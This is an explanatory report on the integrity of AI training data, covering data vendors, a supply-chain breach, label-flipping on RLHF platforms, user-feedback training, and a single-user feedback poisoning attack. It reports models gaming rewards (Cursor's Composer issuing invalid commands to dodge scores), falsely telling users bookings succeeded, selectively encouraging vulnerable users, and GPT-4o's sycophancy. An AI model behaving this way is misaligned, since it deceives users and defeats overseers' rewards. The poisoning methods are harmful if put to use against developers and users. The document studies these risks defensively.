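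Even a small order of training data can change a model. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a Mercor guide to training a version of Qwen3.5, Alibaba's open model, on 1,928 tasks that specialists had prepared. By Mercor's own measurement, the model's first-try success rate on a separate set of 480 problems rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

### One order from request to delivery

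Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) repeats 硅星人's account of an order that passed through China's subcontractors. A leading model developer in Beijing wanted 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming, and budgeted 50 yuan for each, or 5 million yuan (about $740,000) in all. The main contractor kept almost 40% and passed the work on at 30 yuan an item to regional firms in places such as Datong and Baoding. Those firms kept about half of that and split the work among campus agents and people who run group chats for part-time workers. Students in dormitories wrote the answers for 1.5 to 3 yuan each, or 3 to 6% of the developer's price.

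Once the developer hands work to a contractor, it can no longer see who does it. Three layers of middlemen separated the developer from a student who wrote an answer about drug doses, and the contractor probably couldn't have told the developer who wrote it.

Large developers usually inspect only 3 to 5% of a delivery. The subcontractors prepared the first 5% carefully and used a script to fill in the rest. This works only if the supplier can predict which items the buyer will inspect. A random 3% sample of that delivery would have contained 3,000 answers, about 2,850 of them scripted.

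Random sampling would help much less against deliberate steering. The two dishonest disease specialists in the earlier example changed fewer than 40 labels in 100,000. A random 3% sample has about a 30% chance of missing all of them. Otherwise it usually contains one or two, which would look like ordinary mistakes.

American vendors also put several steps between the developer and the worker. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports that Katya, the former journalist who wrote rubrics for Mercor, first answered an advertisement from another company, Crossing Hurdles. Mercor's managers paused her first project two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. A developer that became suspicious of a batch months later might have to trace hundreds of people who had already left.

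Some buyers may prefer not to know where their data comes from. A purchasing manager with long experience of China's leading developers told Z Finance that much of the data trade skirts copyright, privacy and other law, and that outside vendors shield the developer from the legal risk. Z Finance also describes vendors that, instead of using human work, run foreign reasoning models through large networks of accounts, tidy up the output and sell it as premium data. A developer that pays for expert reasoning may therefore be training its model on the output of a competitor's model.

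### The large vendors and how labs buy

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from model developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes the financial document in which The Information, a technology news site, found these figures. By June Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer labs such as Thinking Machines. Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as other large companies start buying evaluation and training services.

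Figures for the other two big vendors are older. Forbes put Surge AI's 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion, according to 硅星人. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine article on the labeling industry, gives a reported $870 million for Scale AI and more than $1 billion for Surge. It also reports that Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, owned about 75% of the company. With a stake that large, he could presumably set policy at a supplier to several competing labs without anyone else's vote.

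Contracts with the newer vendors range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, according to The Information. Individual teams or researchers often make their own deals. Anthropic is one of the labs that have tried many startups. At OpenAI, a central data team manages the vendors.

Chinese developers are reorganizing their purchasing too. In August 2026 ByteDance put buying and acceptance for the whole group under one top-level department, according to Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, took over the company's data department in September. Alibaba has moved purchasing decisions closer to its core researchers.

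Neither arrangement is clearly safer. A central team sees every supplier and can notice when the same fault turns up in two deliveries, but one corrupt member could affect many orders. When researchers buy for themselves, one bad purchase does less damage. However, the same person may choose the vendor, judge the delivery and train on the data without anyone else looking at it.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

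In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. Until then OpenAI, xAI and Google had been major partners of Scale. They had reason to worry, because vendors often work alongside a developer's researchers during training, so they learn about models in development and which abilities the developer is trying to improve (Hovde, 2025, *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*). A competitor that saw a series of orders for tax-law problems, for example, could infer what the next model is meant to be good at.

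Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Reuters attributed the decision to rival labs' fears that strategic and technical information would leak, according to Antoine Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Hovde adds that other customers questioned Scale's neutrality and looked for alternatives.

Hovde and Buteau describe fears about what Meta might learn, but neither reports that Scale gave Meta anything. Meta's stake also created a less discussed incentive, since Meta would benefit if competitors' training data became slightly worse. The customers' reaction is evidence that developers will abandon a vendor over a conflict of interest alone, at least when the conflict is public and other vendors can take the work.

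A similar conflict may be developing in China. Z Finance reports that Alibaba plans to lead a $300 million investment in UniPat AI, which sells evaluations and synthetic data, with Tencent among the other investors. The deal would value UniPat at $2.5 billion. Its founder, Li Kuan, previously worked on training and data at Alibaba's Tongyi lab. If the deal goes through, any other developer that buys from UniPat would be sending its requirements to a company partly owned by two of its competitors.

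### The Mercor breach

Meta still bought data from other vendors after investing in Scale, and in 2026 a breach at one of them, Mercor, put Meta's training methods at risk. The attack came through LiteLLM, a free third-party library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP first attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and through it obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. On March 27, 2026, the group published two malicious versions of the library (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). They stayed online for roughly 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

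The thieves took about four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, it included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility and began auctioning the data.

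Developers were also concerned that the stolen material might have included their criteria for selecting data, their instructions to labelers and their training strategies. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, and the suspension was still in force in July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic made no public comment.

A contractor filed the first class action on April 1. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* later counted at least seven, and lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed material. Screenshots taken to monitor labelers can also show customers' prompts and instructions, which gives the vendor another copy to protect.

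Accounts of the breach describe copying, but stolen credentials sometimes let an intruder edit a database as well as read it. An edited preference label looks like any other. To rule out tampering, a customer would have to compare its deliveries with copies the intruder could not have reached, or have records of who handled each file.

### Sales to Chinese developers

On August 5, 2026, Forbes reported that China's six largest AI labs together spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling companies. The estimate came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who told Forbes they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers labeling services of all kinds, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for training environments.

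According to figures relayed by the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and Mercor gets about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from them. Mercor's revenue for the whole half-year was $614 million, so 2% of one quarter is less than $13 million, or under $50 million at a yearly rate. If the $500 million estimate is right, Mercor accounts for less than a tenth of it.

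There is less evidence about what the vendors sold. In November, ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs. It cautioned that the work and the evidence varied by company, and that not all nine had necessarily sold training environments. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had bought from Mercor, but did not identify the product. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said it believed Surge had sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments had contributed greatly to two of the labs' models.

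US law probably allows most of this. Dagher, who wants the government to ban such sales, writes that "virtually no laws govern" the vendors' dealings with Chinese AI companies. The Justice Department restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rule excludes data that doesn't relate to individuals, and much of what these vendors sell is data of that kind.

Political pressure grew after the New York Post reported on August 30 that Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing all did business with Chinese companies, and that some of them also held US government contracts. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, responded that vendors wanting government contracts should not help develop AI for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. None of the four vendors answered the Post's request for comment, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). *Forcing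 businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treated the demand as a sign of American anxiety. Mercor still plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek more customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

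American critics worry mainly that the sales help Chinese models catch up. The sales also give the vendors some influence over the buyers. A Chinese lab that trains on an American environment adopts the vendor's tests of success, written by people the lab did not choose. Hovde raises the opposite risk, that a vendor under a foreign competitor's control could poison data for American models. Both risks follow from how training works, but neither Hovde nor the reports on the Chinese sales describe a case of either.

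### Offers of shares to purchasing staff

In China, 硅星人 reported conduct closer to bribery, according to Z Finance. Some suppliers reportedly made private promises of small shareholdings or a cut of the profits to staff who could influence purchasing at large technology companies. The supplier would first win a big order and raise money at a high valuation, then quietly transfer the shares. Labelers had no part in the offers in this account.

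Neither outlet names a supplier or recipient, or says how much anyone was promised. The editors' summary of 硅星人's report attributes the promises of shares to unspecified sources. The claim is an allegation about how part of the market works, with no documented case that an outsider could check.

If the account is accurate, the recipients have a reason to accept bad data, because their shares are worth more when the vendor keeps winning orders. A single promise would be enough to get bad data accepted where one researcher both chooses the vendor and judges the data, but where a separate team tests deliveries, the vendor would have to win over someone on that team too.

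Personal connections matter in this market even when no investment is involved. People in the industry told Z Finance that a small data company's main advantage is knowing someone who controls a lab's budget. Suppliers who already know a lab's purchasing managers hear first what the lab will need next month. These tips can give them a two-week head start on finding experts and preparing samples, and also reveal the lab's plans.

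### Stolen secrets and altered data

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality from integrity. A competitor may learn how a model is trained if a vendor fails to keep its customers' data confidential, while corrupted data may change the model itself. Scale's customers feared a loss of confidentiality, and Mercor's may have suffered one.

Among the reported cases, the subcontracted order in Beijing comes closest to tampering, because suppliers knowingly delivered fake answers. But they did it to save money, and nobody chose what the answers would teach the model. None of the accounts of Scale, Mercor, the Chinese sales or the promised shares describes anyone at a vendor changing labels, rubrics or checks to make a model favor something.

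That is only modestly reassuring, because ordinary defects are common enough to hide deliberate ones. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, the records of earlier changes to a program. If a log contains the finished solution, a model can copy it and collect the reward without solving the problem. CMLKevin and Sun also complain of unreliable environments from Chinese vendors and plan to audit them, so they have some interest in the problem being serious.

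Established tests have similar faults. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and that an inspection of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%. If an auditor found a check in such a test that wrongly rewarded code written for one company's cloud service, the many accidental errors around it would make it hard to prove that anyone had put it there on purpose.

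### An experiment with a dishonest training platform

Laboratory work shows that a supplier could tamper with labels selectively using ordinary tools. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a hypothetical customer who uploads preference data to a training platform to make a language model less hateful. The platform secretly runs a classifier to find comparisons that contain hate speech. It then swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some of them and trains the reward model as the customer asked. Customers with other goals would get honest service, so the platform could keep a good reputation.

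The experiment used 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to the classifier. Entezami and Naseh trained two small reward models, built on DistilBERT and GPT-2, and tested them on comparisons with honest labels.

| Hate-speech labels flipped | Share of all labels | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
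| 50% | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

Flipping a quarter of the targeted labels, about 390, lowered the reward models' agreement with people by only one or two percentage points. Even after the platform had flipped every targeted label, the GPT-2 version agreed with people 63% of the time, within the 60 to 75% range of earlier studies. A customer who saw that figure without the honest model's figure for comparison would have little reason to suspect anything. The damage showed in the scores for the targeted subject: on a separate set of texts that included hate speech, the attacked reward models generally gave higher scores than the honest ones.

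Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2 and scored the results with an uncorrupted reward model. Flipping 25% of the targeted labels was enough to shift the language models' behavior noticeably, though the pattern varied with model size. No people judged the outputs, and the largest model had only 762 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The attacker's subject also made up a large share of the dataset, about a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that a platform could carry out this attack, but it is only weak evidence of how much the attack would change a leading commercial model.

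Entezami and Naseh also consider an attacker who doesn't own the platform but alters an open-source training library. They note that one such library, TRL, had more than 8 million downloads. In the LiteLLM attack, outsiders got a malicious version of a popular library into companies' systems, if only for 40 minutes. Those attackers wanted credentials. Code that flipped labels might be harder to notice, since it wouldn't need to send anything out of the company.

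### Reasons for vendors to stay honest

Repeat business gives vendors a strong incentive to be honest. Developers order data, see what the model still can't do, and order more. Mercor gets nine-tenths of its revenue from them. 投中网's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026) describes customers who inspect deliveries repeatedly and can cut or cancel an order that falls short. According to Z Finance, Chinese developers have permanently barred suppliers whose data was poor. A large vendor caught altering labels for a client or a government would probably lose far more than it earned from the job.

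This argument is much weaker for companies that don't expect to last. Some founders admitted at industry meetings that they had no technical advantage and meant to try the business for half a year while budgets were generous. Customers also reacted fairly mildly to the Mercor breach. Meta stopped work, but Mercor earned more in the six months that included the breach than in all of the previous year. Customers might well punish deliberate tampering more severely than a theft that began in someone else's software, but there is no known case to judge by.

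Developers' own tests are a second check. The most thorough test is ablation, in which a developer trains one version of a model with a vendor's data and another without it, then compares them. This should catch the scripted answers in the Beijing order, because they would add little or nothing. It would probably miss a batch that improved the model's programming but also made it slightly favor one company's cloud service. The developer would measure the improvement and might order more from the same vendor. Some buyers only read through samples or train a very small model. Z Finance reports that the same batch has satisfied one developer and disappointed another.

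Z Finance describes data companies that publish very difficult benchmarks, announce that nearly every leading model has failed them, and sell training data that raises the score. A developer that judges the data by its model's new score is relying on the seller's measure of quality.

Competition gives unhappy customers somewhere to go, as it did for those who left Scale. Newer vendors are growing fast. *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (硅谷101, 2026) reports that AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September. Rivals would also have reason to expose a vendor that cheats, and they hire from one another. *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (Forbes, 2026) describes Mercor offering employees of its competitor micro1 signing bonuses of up to $2 million. Employees who switch vendors can reveal misconduct at their old company, but they can also take its customers'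 secrets with them.

Leaving a vendor is difficult, however. Dagher argues that years of repeat orders have concentrated know-how in a few companies, which makes them hard to replace. The practitioners Epoch AI interviewed said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and keeping quality high were hard. A developer in the middle of a training run may therefore accept an explanation from its vendor that it would not accept from a new supplier.

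These incentives also apply mainly to the company as a whole, and an insider's can differ. An employee who took money to change a single rubric would risk being fired and possibly prosecuted, but if the change were discovered, the shareholders would bear most of the financial loss. Mercor's shareholders, for example, own a company valued at $10 billion in 2025.

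## User feedback as a training signal

Users also judge a chatbot's answers, and developers don't pay them or screen them with an interview or test before they can press the thumbs-up button. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from April 2025, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Laboratory experiments suggest that a determined user might exploit the lack of screening. However, the best-documented failure began with OpenAI's own staff, who gave users' approval too much influence over a model and then released it because users liked it.

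### From a click to a training update

Clicking the thumbs-up button first creates a log entry. Training needs only the prompt, the answer and the rating, but developers usually store more. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same practice for its chatbot Claude and says the data is stored for up to five years. When someone who has turned off activity saving sends feedback, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

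Consent settings determine whose reactions can be used for training. OpenAI may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, while Anthropic may do so if they have chosen to allow it. Both companies exclude business customers by default. But if a user who has refused training rates an answer, the conversation may still be used for training. Anthropic applies this to its business customers' employees too, unless the organization's owner turns off the rating buttons. An attacker could therefore opt out of training and use ratings to submit only conversations staged to influence the model. Google, by contrast, promises Workspace users of Gemini Notebook, a research tool, in *What happens when you send feedback* that it won't train on their conversations even if they rate an answer.

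Next, the developer filters the data. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets, and Anthropic uses automated tools to remove or obscure sensitive data. These filters protect privacy, so they would let through a false claim about a drug.

The developer also has to decide which ratings to use, and the people who leave ratings are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people read a flattering answer, and 30 approve while 5 disapprove. Another 1,000 read a candid answer, and 10 approve while 10 disapprove. Among people who rated the answers, the approval rate is 86% for the flattering one and 50% for the candid one, even though at least 96% of readers in each group gave no rating.

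A thumbs-up concerns one answer, while a preference label compares two. Developers can get comparisons by showing some users two answers side by side, as OpenAI does when it tests new models. Google's reviewers suggest better versions of poor answers, which would also give the company a pair to train on. Another option is to train on single ratings directly. A published method for this, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), assigns each rating a penalty:

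penalty = 1 − σ(f · β · (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. As in DPO, r rises as the model becomes more likely to write the rated answer. The model's overall drift is measured by z, β is a setting the developer chooses, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Before training, r and z are both zero and the penalty is 0.5. After a thumbs-up, training reduces the penalty by making the answer more likely. This effect weakens as the answer becomes more likely, and once β(r − z) reaches 2, another thumbs-up has about 42% of its original strength. The formula can use one user's rating of a single answer, without a second answer for comparison or agreement from other users.

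Finally, staff decide how much to weight this reward against the others, as in the earlier example of the flattering answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose in these policies what share of ratings they use in training, how they convert ratings into rewards or how much weight they give them. That omission is unsurprising in documents about privacy, but it leaves users unable to tell how much a click affects training.

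### Learning from what users do

Developers can also infer approval from behavior. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on individual users' interactions with Copilot, its programming assistant, unless they opted out. GitHub lists accepted and edited suggestions, navigation patterns and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings among the data it may use. It had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions, and reports that acceptance rates then rose in several languages.

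User behavior is plentiful but hard to interpret. A user who asks a chatbot to try again may have disliked the answer or may want another option. An hour-long session may mean the product is absorbing or that it can't solve the user's problem. Someone at the company has to decide what each action means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source system for training on users' reactions to code suggestions, gives a simple rule. Pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion, and 10 seconds without pressing it counts as a rejection, even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

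The guide imitates a method from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and has published unusually detailed accounts of training on live use. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

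0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when p is above 25%. If an employee changed the two numbers to 0.9 and −0.1, the threshold would fall to 10%. The model would learn to interrupt programmers more often, even though users' behavior had not changed.

Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of the model and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had previously accepted 250 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 253 of 790, so most of the benefit comes from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

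*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, extends the approach to Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from people using the current version. Software turns their reactions into rewards, and the company updates the model, tests it and releases it if the tests find no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, where some users got the new version and others the old one, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

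During training, Composer also exploited two faults in Cursor's reward. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue them deliberately on hard tasks to avoid a bad score. Engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize code the model hadn't written. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward before the model stopped editing in most cases.

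Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make this sort of cheating harder to get away with, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. The argument is convincing for faults users can see, but a program can run as expected and still contain a security hole, and users may keep such code without complaint.

Users can also affect this reward by withholding their data. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company doesn't train on the data of customers who enable Privacy Mode. Firms with valuable code have the most reason to enable it, so the live reward probably reflects their preferences less than those of other users.

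### Manipulation learned from simulated approval

Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort or advice may never learn that the answer was bad, whereas programmers eventually test an answer by running the code. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on approval does in such cases. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). The ratings came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, except in one setting that used GPT-4o-mini.

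In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to take drugs or steal and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. Such behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

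The experimenters then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from details of their background and gave harmful advice only to them. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of these users. On public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model scored no differently from the original.

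Two countermeasures had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved scores on the public tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

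No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment provides good evidence that the method can produce targeted manipulation, but little evidence of how often commercial training produces it.

Later events support part of the finding. Some versions of the booking model also kept asking for more information instead of admitting the failure, much as Composer later asked questions to avoid risky edits. Five months after the paper, a GPT-4o update trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made a commercial chatbot more flattering. Unlike the therapy model, the chatbot also flattered people who disliked flattery, and in its accounts OpenAI doesn't describe it singling out vulnerable users.

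### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, engineers built many slightly different candidate versions. They combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A new reward can weaken the primary signal even if the primary signal's own weight stays the same. For example, adding a reward with a weight of 0.5 to one with a weight of 1 reduces the original reward's share of the total weight from 100% to 67%.

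OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and its two statements leave some doubt about what was new. In the first, it described thumbs ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models, but in the second, on May 2, it said the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that teams examining the update afterwards concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

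OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results. The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a candidate called HH internally and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. A model trained to earn approval could be expected to score well on these measures, so the A/B tests were a poor way to test whether approval was the wrong target.

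Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account. It says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In both accounts, experts had noticed something wrong before the launch.

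OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI's release process had no such test, so the company had to choose between favorable numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the model's extravagant praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about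 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version from late March known as GG, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly described "the last couple of" updates as sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. The company didn't introduce a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

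Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases show how serious the effects of a chatbot's excessive agreement may be, but they can't be used to measure the harm from one reward, because HH was the default for only a few days.

OpenAI promised that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, it said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when it used their feedback.

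OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Most of the changes concern tests of a finished model, and neither statement specifies who may add a reward signal, change its weight or approve the change. If someone chose another bad weight, OpenAI would still have to notice its effects in the model's behavior, which it failed to do in time with the goblin habit.

Usage also remained a company goal. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

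No attacker took part in the April failure. Staff changed the weighting, testers noticed a problem, and the company released the model anyway.

### One dishonest user

Millions of honest users had changed a model by accident through their feedback, and an attacker would want to do so deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could use only prompts and ratings to change a model for everyone. The version for a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, claims that "a single unprivileged user can induce persistent, system-wide changes".

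The attacker in this design can't write the model's answers, but the prompts lead the model to answer falsely about half the time and accurately the rest. The attacker then approves the false answers and disapproves of the accurate ones. The even split matters because training can't reward an answer that never appears, as in the earlier experiment with the film quotation, and rewarding one that always appears changes little.

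Hillel and colleagues trained two open models, Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. The main results are for Zephyr. In the standard setup, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples and took the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. They also prompted GPT-5, which gave the false answer in 43% of replies. They did not train it, so this result shows only that a leading model would produce the material for an attack.

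| What the attacker wanted | Result when the model chose between two answers | Result when the model answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a made-up animal | 51% or 65% false, depending on the prompts (5% before) | Reverted to its original answers |
| False financial news | 80.7% false (34% before) | Reverted to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% insecure | 60% insecure |

The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on such tests would probably have missed the attack.

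The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. Ordinary ratings of recipes and homework help contain no information about the stock market, so they do little to counteract false ratings about it. The same reasoning applied to the two dishonest disease specialists in the pool of paid labelers. At one rating a minute, a user could produce 100 false ratings in less than two hours.

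The results for free answers are much less alarming, except for code. Even 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 had no lasting effect for the made-up animal and the false news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that introducing a new fact is harder than strengthening a habit the model already has. The model already has a habit of writing insecure code, and a user might well copy that code without noticing, so this is the most worrying of the three results.

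The training method mattered too. With DPO, the experimenters report effects of 11% for choices between two answers and 5% for free-form answers. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but the numbers are much lower.

All of this assumes that the developer trains directly on the ratings, keeps the attacker's prompts and does not filter the data. A developer that first trains a reward model might be harder to attack, since falsifying reward-model labels alone had no meaningful effect in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Most tests also gave the attacker an unrealistically large share of the feedback, as one user will hardly ever supply 10% of the feedback on a popular chatbot. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. They contacted major providers about the vulnerability and describe no case of anyone using it against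 a commercial product.

### Safeguards against dishonest feedback

Checks on individual users would not have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because those users rated honestly. Such checks could, however, make a deliberate attack take much more work. If a developer receives 5 million ratings a week and trains on a random 100,000, each rating has a 2% chance of selection, so an attacker who wants 100 ratings in the training set must submit about 5,000. Submitting them by hand at one a minute would take 83 hours, though a script could do it much faster.

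A rate limit slows the attack. At 50 ratings a day, one account would need 100 days to submit 5,000, and by then the developer might have trained a new model. A cap on how many ratings from one account can enter each training run is stronger, because waiting doesn't help. If the cap were 10 ratings per account, applied before sampling, the attacker would need 500 accounts. That would stop most lone users, but a government or a company that sells fake accounts could probably manage it.

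Caps also limit accidental distortion. If every rating counts equally, the people who use the product most can have the greatest influence on it, including some whose dependence on it is harming them. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

Weighting ratings by account reputation gives more influence to users with a long history, a paid subscription or a record of sensible ratings. This makes new fake accounts less useful, but attackers can buy or steal old ones. They can also rate honestly for months before the attack, just as a dishonest labeler can rate honestly on every subject except one. The method also gives honest new users less influence.

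Reviewing feedback before training on it would probably catch crude versions of the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, because the prompts look contrived to anyone who reads them. Google comes closest to documenting this safeguard. Its privacy notice says that specially trained teams review feedback and the conversations around it to find and report problems that users raise, but Google doesn't say whether it reviews every rating before training on it.

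Review is harder to combine with Cursor's method. People can't read billions of tokens within a five-hour cycle, and holding the data for a week would defeat the purpose, since the method works best on reactions to the current version. An automated filter could keep up, but the booking experiment suggests that training may produce harmful behavior that the filter doesn't recognize. Cursor documents other protections: large batches of data, tests before each release and monitoring for sudden changes in behavior. These should catch a general decline in quality, but they might miss a change confined to one rarely used programming library.

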